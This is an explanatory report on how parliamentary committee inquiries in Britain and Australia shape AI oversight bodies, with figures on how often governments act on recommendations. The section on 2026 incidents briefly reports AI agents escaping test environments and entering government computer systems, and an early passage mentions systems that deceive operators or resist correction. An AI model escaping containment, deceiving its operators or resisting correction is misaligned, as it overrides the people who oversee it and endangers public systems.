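# How Legislative Committee Inquiries Turn AI Risk Research into Government Institutions

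## How a committee inquiry works and what it can do

In a committee inquiry, a group of legislators takes evidence on a subject and publishes a report. Legislatures hold inquiries on subjects from gambling to plastic pollution, and in recent years they have held them on artificial intelligence. In Britain, the House of Lords has had one committee on AI and another on AI weapons. In March 2024, the Australian Senate set up a committee on the adoption of AI. Researchers who study the dangers of AI often give evidence to these inquiries. The committee sometimes recommends that the government create a public body to test AI models or regulate the companies that build them, and the government sometimes does so.

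AI risk research is the study of how AI systems can cause harm, how serious the harm might be, and what would reduce it. The field has no agreed boundary. British ministers set up a testing institute in 2023, and *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, listed four areas for the institute's first tests: misuse (whether a model would help someone attack computer networks or acquire weapons), effects on society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of a model's own safeguards, and loss of control, meaning systems that deceive their operators or resist correction. Researchers work in AI companies, universities, non-profit groups and government institutes. The department observed that in 2023 most testing of the most advanced models took place inside the leading companies, and outsiders could not verify the results.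 The British government also commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead the International AI Safety Report, a shared summary of the field. The plan for the report ruled out policy recommendations, so a researcher who wants a new institution has to argue for it separately.

### The stages of an inquiry

The stages are much the same in London and Canberra. A recent British example is the inquiry into AI by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has six members from each house of Parliament. According to the membership list in the committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Labour, the governing party, holds half of the twelve seats, and Conservatives, Liberal Democrats and one peer without a party hold the rest.

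An inquiry begins with terms of reference, the questions that limit what the committee can consider. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025) records the chair, Lord Alton of Liverpool, reading out seven draft questions at a hearing on 2 July 2025. None mentioned a regulator, but one was about what any future legislation would need in order to protect human rights, which left room for witnesses to propose a regulator. In Australia, the committee and the responsible minister often negotiate the terms, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Infosheet 4*, a guide to committees of the lower house.

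The committee next issues a call for evidence, an open invitation to send written submissions. This one ran for six weeks, from 25 July to 5 September 2025, according to *UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights call for evidence* (2025) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. Anyone may respond, and the Institute for Government, a British think tank, lists academics, think tanks, industry and lobby groups among the usual respondents. The committee received more than 70 submissions, including one from the ICO.

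Committees then invite some of those who wrote in, and others, to answer questions at a hearing. *RAi UK Submission in response to the Call for Evidence* (Kiden, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2025) sets out the views of eight researchers on the human rights problems of AI and on possible changes to the law. On 29 October, Sarah Kiden gave oral evidence based on the submission. In the UK Parliament's transcript of that day's testimony, a witness complained that ministers had no comprehensive plan for the risks described in "their own International AI Safety Report". The complaint brought research produced for another purpose into the parliamentary record.

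The committee held ten hearings. It questioned regulators on 4 February 2026 and finished on 25 February with the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and executives from Meta and Microsoft, as Computer Weekly reported in *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. Karen Yeung, a law professor at Birmingham, was its specialist adviser throughout. British committees can appoint such advisers, often academics, and pay them by the day. Researchers can therefore also influence an inquiry as advisers, probably more than they could through a single submission, though few get the chance.

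Committees then settle their reports in private. In the House of Commons, the chair puts forward a draft and members propose amendments. According to the UK Parliament's guide for MPs, *Considering and amending reports*, committees agree the vast majority of reports without a vote. A member who disagrees can force votes, which go into the published minutes, but there is no formal minority report. In Australia, by contrast, senators can attach dissenting reports or additional comments once the committee has settled its text. The Parliament of Australia's brief on Senate committees, *No. 4*, describes dissent as "not uncommon".

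The Joint Committee on Human Rights agreed its report on 9 September 2026 and published it on 14 September, more than six months after the last hearing and fourteen months after the first. In the meantime, Britain had changed prime minister and Narayan had been promoted to a post in which he attends cabinet. The committee argued that its evidence was still relevant because he had stayed in the job, but conceded that no report could keep pace with AI.

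The Joint Committee on Human Rights made 20 recommendations, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026). In its press notice, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee summarised the central ones: an AI bill, a ban on some uses of AI, prior approval for high-risk systems, and a single independent regulator with the power to impose sanctions.

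The last stage is the government response, the formal written reply to the recommendations. It was due on 14 November. The *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December by the campaign group Open Rights Group, protested that no response had appeared.

### How long governments have to reply

| Chamber | Time to reply | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| UK House of Commons | Two months | Government undertaking; the committee can agree to a longer period |
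| Australian Senate | Three months | Senate resolution of 14 March 1973 |
| Australian House of Representatives | Six months | House resolution of 29 September 2010 |

The UK Parliament's *Select Committees* gives the British response period as "usually" 60 days. The Senate's period appears in the Parliament of Australia's *Government responses outstanding to committee reports*. Australian joint committees, which have members from both houses, fall under both Australian rules. According to a note to the Parliament of Australia's list of overdue replies, the 2010 resolution allows six months for joint reports, but the Senate's three-month requirement still applies to any report tabled there.

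Since 1994 the Senate has also expected the government to respond to dissenting reports and additional comments, so a proposal the majority rejects can get a reply even if only one senator supports it.

These deadlines have little force. Gill (2023), writing for Australia's Parliamentary Library, found that successive governments had regularly missed them, apparently without consequence. The oldest report still unanswered at that point dated from 2002. In February 2026, the independent MP Kate Chaney told the prime minister that, of 78 committee reports since 2022, the government had answered four within six months and had not answered 57 at all (Chaney, 2026). The delay in responding to the Senate's AI committee was typical. The committee published its final report in November 2024, and the Australian Government (2026) tabled its response sixteen months later, on 1 April 2026.

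When a government does reply, its exact wording matters. Gill lists the usual responses: a government may support, accept or agree to a recommendation, agree in part or in principle, note it, or decline it. Noting a recommendation does not commit a minister to anything. Acceptance means that the government agrees fully or in part, while implementation means that someone later carries out the recommendation, whatever the reply said. The two differ often enough that researchers count them separately.

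### Recommending and legislating

Britain and Australia both have Westminster systems, in which ministers sit in the legislature and normally control its lower house. Committees there can question a minister, and many can summon witnesses and demand documents, but they cannot make the government do what they recommend. Action is the responsibility of the executive, as the Parliament of Australia tells readers of its guide. This holds even when the subject is a bill. A Senate committee can suggest amendments to a bill but has no power to make them. (The House of Commons does amend bills in committee, but it uses separate bill committees for that, and they do not conduct inquiries of this kind.)

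A committee of the US Congress can hold hearings on a bill and then vote on amendments to its text in a session called a markup. If the changes are extensive, the committee can report a "clean bill", a new version with a new number, according to the US House of Representatives' *In Committee*. Committees can also start legislation of their own.

In June 2026, the US House science committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The center is the federal office that tests advanced AI models. The bill still had to pass both chambers before going to the president. A British committee could only have asked a minister to introduce such a bill. A researcher in Washington can therefore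 usefully give a committee draft clauses, while one in London or Canberra would do better to offer a recommendation that a minister could carry out.

### Kinds of oversight body

An oversight body is a public body that advises on, tests or regulates AI. Committees have asked for all three kinds, which differ greatly.

An advisory council gives the government opinions but has no power over companies. In Australia, for example, the attorney-general's department uses the Copyright and AI Reference Group to consult interested parties on how copyright law should treat AI.

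Most AI safety institutes are testing institutes, which examine AI models and study their risks, and most have no power to regulate. The Australian Government gave its AI Safety Institute A$29.8 million over four years, and A$7.9 million a year after that, to test frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and advise ministers and regulators. It said the institute "will not be a regulator". Companies voluntarily let Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly also called the AI Safety Institute, test their models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of a legal right of access to models among the gaps in British law.

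A regulator enforces rules and can penalise those who break them. Australia's eSafety Commissioner enforces the Online Safety Act 2021, which covers some harms done with AI. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that Britain has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI but none devoted to it. The human rights committee has proposed creating one.

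Bodies also differ in who can abolish them. Ministers set up an executive-created body, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, without legislation and can close it the same way. A statutory body, such as the eSafety Commissioner, exists under an act of the legislature, and ending it normally takes another act. Any kind of body can in principle be set up either way, but a regulator nearly always needs a statute because ministers cannot, on their own authority, grant powers to fine or compel companies. A testing institute can be set up either way in practice too, and Obernolte's bill is an attempt to move one from executive to statutory footing.

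### The links that must hold

For research to end up as a lasting institution by this route, five things have to happen in turn.

1. Research becomes evidence. Someone has to put it to the committee before the call closes and within the terms of reference.
2. Evidence becomes a recommendation. The members have to believe it, and enough of them have to agree on what should follow.
3. The recommendation becomes a commitment. Ministers have to accept it, in the formal response or somewhere else.
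4. The commitment becomes a funded body, with a budget and staff.
5. The body survives changes of minister and of government, with its purpose more or less intact.

The chance that the whole sequence succeeds is the product of the chances at each step. To use invented numbers, if each of the five steps had an 80 per cent chance of success once the previous one had succeeded, the sequence would work about one time in three. At 50 per cent a step, it would work about one time in thirty. Strong evidence mostly improves the odds of the first two steps, and has less effect on whether a treasury funds the body or a later minister keeps it open.

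The human rights inquiry has completed the first two steps. Researchers gave evidence and the committee recommended a regulator, although it received more than 70 submissions and it is hard to tell which of them influenced it. The third step depends on a reply that is overdue.

Governments do not always follow this order. They sometimes carry out a recommendation without publishing a response, or create a body for their own reasons while an inquiry's report is still unanswered. Australia's government had already funded its AI Safety Institute when it replied to the Senate committee, so the date of the reply does not show whether the inquiry influenced that decision.

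## How often governments do what committees recommend

Several researchers have counted how often governments act on committee recommendations. British governments have accepted about two in five, wholly or partly, and carried out a similar share. The success rate was lower for recommendations that called for a large policy change, between one in seven and one in five. Rates in Australia's federal parliament are mostly lower than the British average and depend heavily on the type of committee.

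These counts start from a recommendation that already exists, and they are no guide to whether a new body lasts.

### The British count

The main study is *Selective Influence* (2011), by Meg Russell and Meghan Benton of University College London. Russell and Benton took seven House of Commons select committees and traced their recommendations from 1997 to 2010. They compared 1,831 recommendations with the government's replies and judged that ministers had accepted 40 per cent. They also looked for what the government later did about 1,334 recommendations, and found that it had implemented 592, or 44 per cent. (Some of the study's tables print 46 per cent, which does not match the counts.)

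Both figures include partial success, which makes up most of the total. Brennan breaks down the British replies in *Analysing Government Responses to Committee Reports*, a paper mainly about Australia. Ministers fully accepted 12 per cent of recommendations and partly or implicitly accepted another 28 per cent. They neither accepted nor rejected 25 per cent, partly or implicitly rejected 28 per cent, and fully rejected 5 per cent. A government can partly accept a recommendation for a new institution without creating one. For example, a minister who answers a call for an AI regulator by asking existing regulators to coordinate their work on AI has arguably accepted it in part.

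Russell and Benton also graded recommendations by how much they would change policy. About 40 per cent were for small changes, which ministers were the most likely to accept. Ministers accepted 34 per cent of recommendations for medium changes and 14 per cent of those for large changes (15 of 105). Governments implemented 18 (21 per cent) of the 85 large changes that Russell and Benton could code for implementation.

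Those last two rates come from small numbers. With 15 successes in 105, the 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of underlying rates that fit the data reasonably well) runs from roughly 9 to 22 per cent. For 18 in 85, it runs from about 14 to 31 per cent. The true uncertainty is probably wider, because these calculations treat each recommendation as independent, when several may come from one report and one minister may answer them all on the same day.

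Russell and Benton estimated that governments accepted more than 200 medium or large recommendations a year across all Commons committees, and they concluded that committees were "considerably influential". That is a fair description of the committee system as a whole, but it is less encouraging for someone making a single large request, for whom the one-in-seven rate matters more than the total.

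### Britain since 2010

Russell and Benton's data end just as the Commons changed how it fills its committees. MPs have elected most committee chairs since 2010; before that, party managers had a large say in the choice. Their sample also had only two opposition chairs, too few to show whether a chair's party makes a difference. Marsh (2017) quotes an Institute for Government study in which White found that elections had given opposition chairs "greater legitimacy" and had narrowed the gap between them and chairs from the governing party. Many opposition chairs had previously been weak because they needed votes from other parties to get anything done.

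Committees also received much more press coverage. Mentions of the Home Affairs Committee rose from 302 in 2010 to 2,033 in 2012, and mentions of all committees rose to between two and a half and three times their 2010 level within four years, according to Civil Service World's *the increasing importance of Parliamentary select committees*. More prominent committees may get more of what they ask for, but their chairs may also choose more contentious subjects and ask for more, which would lower the acceptance rate even if the committees' influence grew. The British averages are therefore best used as a starting point, and could be off by some margin in either direction.

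Results for particular kinds of inquiry can differ greatly from the average. Caygill describes a 1993 study of committees and environmental policy, in which Hawes found that governments accepted 60 per cent of recommendations. Between 2010 and 2015, the Commons Justice Committee influenced penal policy mostly through inquiries that it began on its own initiative or on niche subjects. It had less effect when it examined the government's flagship plans. This is some evidence in favour of agenda-setting reports, which address matters the government has not yet taken up. Ministers lose face by changing a policy they have announced, so they can adopt a committee's idea more easily before they have a policy of their own.

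British governments eventually replied to 2,493 of the 2,723 Commons committee reports that called for a response, or 91.6 per cent, according to PSA Parliaments (2019), a group of academics who study legislatures. Since the mid-1990s the rate has fallen below 90 per cent only in the last parliamentary session before a general election. The overdue reply to the human rights committee's AI report is weak evidence about what ministers intend, because most late replies arrive unless an election comes first.

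### Australia: who asks matters most

Australia's federal government often does not respond to committee recommendations. Brennan looked at 22 reports by committees of the House of Representatives, the lower house, from the parliament of 2013 to 2016. Roughly two years after that parliament ended, the government had not responded to 131 of the reports' 258 recommendations. It had agreed to 34 and partly agreed to five, an acceptance rate of 15 per cent.

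The acceptance rate depends on how one counts unanswered recommendations and vague replies. It is 15 per cent of all recommendations, but doubles to 31 per cent if the unanswered ones are left out. If replies that agree "in principle" count as acceptance, it rises to 23 per cent of all recommendations. More than half of the answered recommendations were either noted or agreed to in principle, and only 14 of the 258 were rejected outright.

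Brennan compared this with the lower house in New South Wales, Australia's most populous state. The state government had answered every report in the sample, taking six and a half months on average, compared with 22 months for the federal government. It had fully or partly agreed to 53 per cent of 212 recommendations. Brennan could not tell whether the state's ministers took committees more seriously or its committees asked for less. Researchers would gain from copying the state's example only if the first explanation is right.

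An older study, Monk's *A statistical analysis of government responses to committee reports*, did more to separate the possible causes. Monk drew a random sample of 76 federal reports from between the 2001 and 2004 elections. Each report had to ask the government for at least one new action, rather than only endorse what ministers were already doing. The government accepted at least one recommendation in 48 of the 76 reports, or 63.2 per cent. (The *David Monk* author page at APO, an Australian policy library, gives 60.0 per cent for another version of the paper.) The average acceptance rate per report was 35.2 per cent.

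Behind that average were very different rates for each type of committee:

| Type of committee, 2001–04 | Who had the majority | Average acceptance rate | Reports with at least one acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint (both houses) | Government | 54.0% | Highest of the four |
| Senate legislation | Government | 30.5% | 38.5% |
| House of Representatives | Government | 22.4% | 70% |
| Senate references and select | Opposition | 13.6% | Between the House and Senate legislation rates |

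Monk attributes the bottom row to politics. Governments have rarely controlled the Senate, so its references committees (which investigate whatever the Senate sends them) gave the opposition an uncommon official platform, which it used to challenge ministers. Monk grouped these with select committees, which the Senate appoints for a single inquiry and which worked in much the same way. A select committee conducted the Senate's recent inquiry on AI, but the 13.6 per cent rate does not apply directly to that inquiry. The rate probably resulted from the opposition's majority and the choice of hostile subjects, and a select committee does not necessarily have either. Brennan expected select committees to do better than average and excluded them from the sample so that they would not inflate the results.

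By contrast, the government accepted something from most House committee reports, but not much. It often replied by listing work it had already begun. In ten reports, only one member dissented, and only once. Monk took this as a sign that the committees were conducting "safe" inquiries.

A later version of the work, which Brennan summarises, covered 100 reports from the same parliament. On average, the committee majority made 11 recommendations and the government accepted three, or 27 per cent. Ministers accepted virtually no minority recommendations, although under the Senate's rules a dissenting senator can expect a reply.

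### Separating the causes

Senate references committees had an opposition majority, often split along party lines, and got the most press coverage, so comparing raw rates cannot show which of these mattered. Monk used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one characteristic while holding the others constant.

The first model estimated the chance that the government would accept at least one recommendation in a report. Monk's reference point was an imaginary report from a joint committee with four recommendations, little press coverage and the support of ten members out of 12. The model gave it a 76 per cent chance. Changing one feature at a time moved that figure as follows:

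| Change to the report | Estimated chance of at least one acceptance |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| All 12 members agree | 93% |
| Only 8 of 12 agree | 43% |
| Eight recommendations | 90% |
| Two recommendations | 64% |
| Heavy press coverage | 96% |
| No press coverage | 73% |
| Subject is terrorism | 27% |
| A Senate references committee wrote it | 14% |

Agreement among committee members had one of the most statistically reliable effects. Monk compared the effect of adding recommendations to buying more lottery tickets, because a longer list is more likely to contain something the government likes. This doesn't help someone who cares about only one item on the list.

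The second model used only the 48 reports that had at least one recommendation accepted, to find what raised the share accepted. Agreement did not appear in that model, but the kind of request mattered. Acceptance rates were 22 percentage points higher for reports about how agencies managed themselves than for reports about policy, and 29 points higher for reports on bills. Monk counted a report as a policy report if most of its recommendations involved new programmes, legislation or significant funding, as nearly any proposal for a new AI body would. For House committees and for reports on administration, longer lists of recommendations also went with lower acceptance rates, probably because committees put their best ideas first and add weaker ones later.

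These numbers are uncertain, partly because 76 reports are few for a model with seven characteristics. Monk also dropped the characteristics that predicted poorly and then tested the model on the same reports, which tends to overstate accuracy. The model classified 82 per cent of them correctly, compared with 63 per cent for always guessing success. Some estimates also describe kinds of report that were very rare. The model gives a House committee report with two dissenters among 12 members only a 17 per cent chance of any success, but House committees almost never had dissenters, and 70 per cent of their actual reports had some success.

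The estimates also do not show what causes governments to act on a report. Newspapers may cover a report because ministers already care about the subject, and members may agree on one because its requests are mild. Monk did not assume that an identical report would fail because a references committee had written it. More likely, such committees chose different topics and took a different tone.

### Estimating the odds for an AI regulator

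In September 2026, the British Parliament's human rights committee recommended a new AI regulator with its own staff and the power to impose penalties. A sensible estimate of the chance that the government will follow such a recommendation starts with a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough for their success rate to be informative. Several sets look similar, but their success rates differ widely.

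| Reference class | Accepted | Implemented |
|---|---|---|
| All recommendations, seven Commons committees (Russell and Benton) | 40% | 44% |
| Medium changes, same committees | 34% | – |
| Large changes, same committees | 14% | 21% |
| Australian joint committees (Monk) | 54% | – |
| Australian Senate references and select committees (Monk) | 14% | – |
| Australian House committees (Brennan) | 15% | – |
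| New South Wales lower house (Brennan) | 53% | – |

Monk's 54 per cent figure for joint committees does not apply here, even though the human rights committee is one. Of Monk's 33 joint reports, 21 came from committees set up by acts of parliament, including the public accounts committee, which ordinarily deals with how agencies run themselves. Requests about such matters are easier to grant. The size of the request is a better guide than the kind of committee, and a regulator that needs a new law, a budget and powers over some of the world's richest companies is a large change. That leaves the British rates of 14 per cent for acceptance and 21 per cent for implementation as the ones to use.

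It is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that the chance of getting a regulator is 3 per cent. That would be a mistake. The 21 per cent is a share of all the large recommendations that Russell and Benton followed up, whether or not ministers had accepted them. The correct relationship is:

P(implemented) = P(accepted) × P(implemented, if accepted) + P(not accepted) × P(implemented, if not accepted)

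If governments had carried out every large change they accepted, those changes would account for 14 of the 21 percentage points in the implementation rate. The other seven would have to come from the 86 per cent of recommendations that ministers did not accept, so governments would have implemented about 8 per cent of those, or one in twelve. The share would be higher if governments broke some of their promises. This is tentative evidence that governments sometimes carry out recommendations they did not initially accept, because the acceptance and implementation rates come from somewhat different sets of recommendations and the gap between them could be due to chance.

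Multiplying discounts can also count the same feature twice. In Britain, recommendations for large changes were accepted at about 36 per cent of the average rate, and in Australia, those from Senate references committees were accepted at about 39 per cent of the average rate. Applying both discounts to the 40 per cent baseline gives a large request from such a committee a chance of under 6 per cent. But that may be too low, since these opposition-led committees may do badly partly because they ask for larger changes. Separate discounts for needing legislation, costing money and being controversial can overlap in the same way, because those features make a new regulator a large change.

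The 14 and 21 per cent figures include partial success, and a partly adopted proposal for a regulator may be worth little. Across all British recommendations, 40 per cent were accepted at least in part and 12 per cent in full, so three-tenths of those accepted were accepted in full. If the same proportion held for large changes, ministers would fully accept about 4 per cent of them. The proportion could easily be lower for large changes, since they have more parts to cut.

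A reasonable starting estimate is therefore that a recommendation for an AI regulator has roughly a 10 to 25 per cent chance of leading to a recognisable step in that direction, and perhaps a 5 per cent chance of producing the body the committee described. These estimates are judgements based on old data about other subjects, so anyone with good current information should adjust them. They should be higher if the governing party has promised a bill or a minister privately supports the idea, and lower if the government has just announced the opposite policy. An estimate of 60 per cent would require a good deal of such information.

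A researcher who has not yet persuaded a committee has a lower chance of success. If the chance that the committee asks for a regulator is one in three, and the chance that a recognisable step follows is one in five, the combined chance is about 7 per cent. Trying can still be a good use of a few weeks if the institution would matter enough.

The same method gives a higher figure for a smaller request. A testing institute that ministers can set up without legislation is arguably a medium change, and the British government accepted 34 per cent of recommendations for changes of that size.

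### What counting misses

Committees can raise their success rates by asking for less. According to a post on post-legislative scrutiny (reviews of how existing acts have worked) published by the London School of Economics, committee staff sometimes consider the government's likely reply when drafting a recommendation, though how much varies by committee and issue. Some of the recommendations in that research were only for a review or for ministers to consider something, which a government can easily agree to. Russell and Benton addressed part of this problem by grading requests by size. Monk's rule that a report must ask for new action addresses another part, but it gives minor and major requests the same weight.

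Committees sometimes recommend action the government would have taken anyway. If the government had begun the action before the committee tabled its report, Monk coded the reply as a rejection, since the report had produced nothing new. Action begun afterwards counted as acceptance. Monk conceded that this rule was arbitrary. A committee can get credit under it for a plan that officials drafted long before the report but happened to announce a week after it. A committee can also lose credit when a department works out from the questions at a hearing what the committee will recommend and acts before the report is published, which Monk called "bureaucratic anticipation". Australia's AI Safety Institute would pass Monk's test on timing alone, because the government announced it after the Senate committee had reported, whether or not the report led to it.

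Committees can influence government without recommending anything. Brennan reports Benton and Russell's suggestion that the most important effect of committees may also be the least visible, which is that officials consider how a decision would sound if they had to defend it before a committee. Counting government replies misses any bad policy that a department quietly dropped for this reason. Inquiries also educate committee members, some of whom later become ministers, and give a hearing to people who have failed to interest a minister directly. Researchers who give evidence on AI may do some good in these ways even when the committee recommends nothing they asked for, but this would be hard to prove and is too convenient an excuse to rely on.

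Delay distorts the figures as well. In September 2014, an Australian joint committee published *Pivot North*, a report on developing the country's north. The government announced funding for several of the recommended measures in June 2015 but did not formally respond until October 2017. Anyone counting formal responses in 2016 would have scored the report as a failure, even though the government had announced the funding a year earlier. Brennan thought such cases were exceptional. Delayed adoption, where a government first declines a recommendation and later carries it out, can take even longer, so a study may end before it happens.

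Governments do not reliably change their position when a committee asks again. In 2013, a House committee made 11 recommendations about crimes at sea, following a coroner's inquest into a death on a cruise ship. The government agreed to two. Dissatisfied, the committee held a second inquiry, into the government's reply, and complained that "noted" and "agreed in principle" gave no indication of further action. It asked for an answer within six months. The government answered after about 15 months and did not change its position.

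A government can also accept a recommendation without fully carrying it out. Another House committee discovered in 2015 that the Australian Treasury had stopped implementing a recommendation it had formally agreed to, without telling the auditors or the committee concerned. In Britain, an LSE blog post on the Public Accounts Committee, which examines how departments spend money, found that departments tended to report recommendations for research and data as complete before the results were known. Those recommendations also took the longest to complete. The government was quickest and most thorough with changes to its internal management and to how it guided and controlled arm's-length bodies, which are public bodies that operate at some distance from ministers. Committees may therefore find it easier to improve an existing AI institute than to get a new one created.

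Easy requests and plans already under way make committees look more influential than they are, while anticipation and delay make them look less so, and these errors don't neatly cancel out. Some of the errors are smaller for a proposal as specific as a new public body, because it is fairly easy to check whether the body exists, has a budget and does what the committee asked. It is still hard to tell whether the body would have existed without the inquiry.

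## Choosing the moment

The success rates above are averages across good and bad times to ask. A government can decline a proposal one year and carry it out the next because of an accident, a new minister or a gap in the parliamentary timetable. British AI policy since 2022 is a useful case because three prime ministers (Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham) answered similar questions about testing and legislation differently.

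### Kingdon's account of policy windows

The best-known account of political timing comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who held more than 200 interviews about health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), Kingdon argued that problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently. Problems gain attention when accidents happen or statistics worsen, and later lose it. Proposals circulate for years among specialists, who revise them and drop those that look unworkable or too expensive. Politics changes with elections, the public mood and the people in office.

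A policy window is a limited period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Kingdon found that someone usually has to bring them together, and called such people policy entrepreneurs. They keep a proposal ready, often for years, and present it as the answer to whatever problem ministers are worried about. Some windows, such as budgets, are scheduled, while others open without warning. A window closes when ministers think they have dealt with the problem, a supporter loses office, or nobody has a workable proposal.

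This account is easy to apply too generously, because whenever a new body appears, one can say that a window must have been open. A fair test requires judging the problem, the proposal and the politics separately from the result, and including periods when no new body appeared. Kingdon also studied a system in which power is widely shared, whereas a British prime minister with a majority needs far fewer people to agree.

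### Downing Street moves first, 2022–23

The House of Commons science committee opened an inquiry into the governance of AI in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the inquiry ran for 19 months. When it opened, the government had published only an outline of its approach to AI regulation, so the inquiry was close to the agenda-setting kind, which the British evidence slightly favours.

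Ministers announced a taskforce on advanced models in April 2023, without waiting for the first committee to finish its inquiry, and the technology investor Ian Hogarth became its chair. In September, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee began its own inquiry. The record of its first hearing, *Large language models* (2023), lists Hogarth as a witness for what was by then the Frontier AI Taskforce. The government had already created a body in the field that both committees were studying.

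The pressure for a permanent institute seems to have come from AI companies and from Sunak. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a May 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating, with serious consequences for jobs and national security, and that the pace surprised even them. Ministers had announced the taskforce a month earlier, so the meeting can't explain why the taskforce existed, though it may explain why Sunak wanted something bigger.

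Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, gave the Commons inquiry a compatible account on 8 November 2023, the week after the summit. In the transcript, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), Clifford describes the summit as a decision the prime minister had made that summer, and sets out the reasoning behind it:

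- OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million training GPT-4. Clifford expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much, and nobody could say in advance what those models would be able to do.
- Companies could not test properly for the worst national security risks, because they lacked the government's knowledge of cyber and biological threats.
- OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before release, when it had no serious competitor. Commercial pressure would make that hard to repeat.

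This was an argument for government testing to begin soon. Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute at the summit, where nine companies and a group of governments agreed to work together to test the next generation of models before release. Clifford spoke of "what is becoming the AI Safety Institute", which suggests how it could start so quickly. Ministers formed it from the taskforce, which already had staff and agreements with companies on access to models.

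When the Commons committee published an interim report at the end of August 2023, it mainly asked for a bill, and Sunak had already announced the summit. Sunak's and Clifford's accounts both begin in Downing Street, and Burnham also credits Sunak. An earlier committee or witness may have suggested a testing institute, but these accounts give no reason to think the suggestion was decisive.

The inquiry was still useful for scrutiny. When the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, in December 2023, it could ask about an institute that Parliament had never voted on. But the researchers who most influenced the institute's creation probably did so by reaching the prime minister or the taskforce.

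### A promise without a bill, 2024–26

The committee published its final report in May 2024, days after Sunak had called a general election. Labour won in July, and its ministers wrote the government response, which appeared on 10 January 2025 in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025).

Judged by the recommendations it accepted, the government's reply was a success for the committee. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) reports that ministers agreed Britain needed AI-specific legislation. They promised to consult "shortly" on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and to put the institute on a statutory footing.

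Labour originally planned to introduce a narrow bill soon after taking office. It would have required companies to submit large language models to the institute for testing. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* reports that ministers put this off in favour of a wider AI bill, which would also cover copyright and would not be ready for the next King's Speech, when the government announces its bills for the session. The wider scope meant more opponents and more drafting.

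MPs kept asking about the promised legislation. In July 2025, one asked whether the technology secretary would give the institute statutory powers. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that the junior minister Feryal Clark called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and said existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* says its writer had asked for the date of the consultation and received a general statement about working with regulators. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary who had made the promise, moved to another department in September 2025, when Labour faced mounting criticism for failing to deliver binding regulation, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*. That November, a minister told the Lords that the government could not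 confirm the timing of any AI bill, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025).

The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained 37 bills. Jones (2026) noted in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* that none was a standalone AI bill. One of them, the Regulating for Growth Bill, gave a statutory footing to regulatory "sandboxes", which temporarily relax rules so that businesses can try out new products, as Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* explains. Ministers had found parliamentary time to loosen rules on AI products but not to legislate for the institute that tests the models.

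The institute, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, is therefore still a body created by the executive. On its website, it describes itself as a directorate of the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology, which means it is a section of the department with no legal existence of its own. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that only legislation could end the institute's reliance on companies' goodwill for access to models.

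### What the incidents of 2026 changed

In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped from test environments and got into government computer systems. After one incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the UK Parliament published a letter asking ministers whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough.

The institute's dependence on goodwill became a practical problem in September, when the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from it until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* describes how an opposition leader raised a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, and how Burnham, prime minister since July, answered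 that AI posed risks to national security but could also help reduce them.

Ministers were considering their options but hadn't chosen one. On 23 September, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) wrote that the government could not agree how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover.

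Narayan set out the first measures in a written statement on 12 October. In it, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, said that:

- officials were planning how the government should respond when an AI agent causes serious harm;
- an urgent extension would follow two pilot schemes in which departments had used AI to find and address 1,352 weaknesses in government software;
- ministers might strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords, for example on the reporting of near misses;
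- the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, under Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, would lead the wider work.

This taskforce coordinates policy and is separate from the one that became the institute, though the two have people in common. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) shows that Leung became the taskforce's security adviser at the same time.

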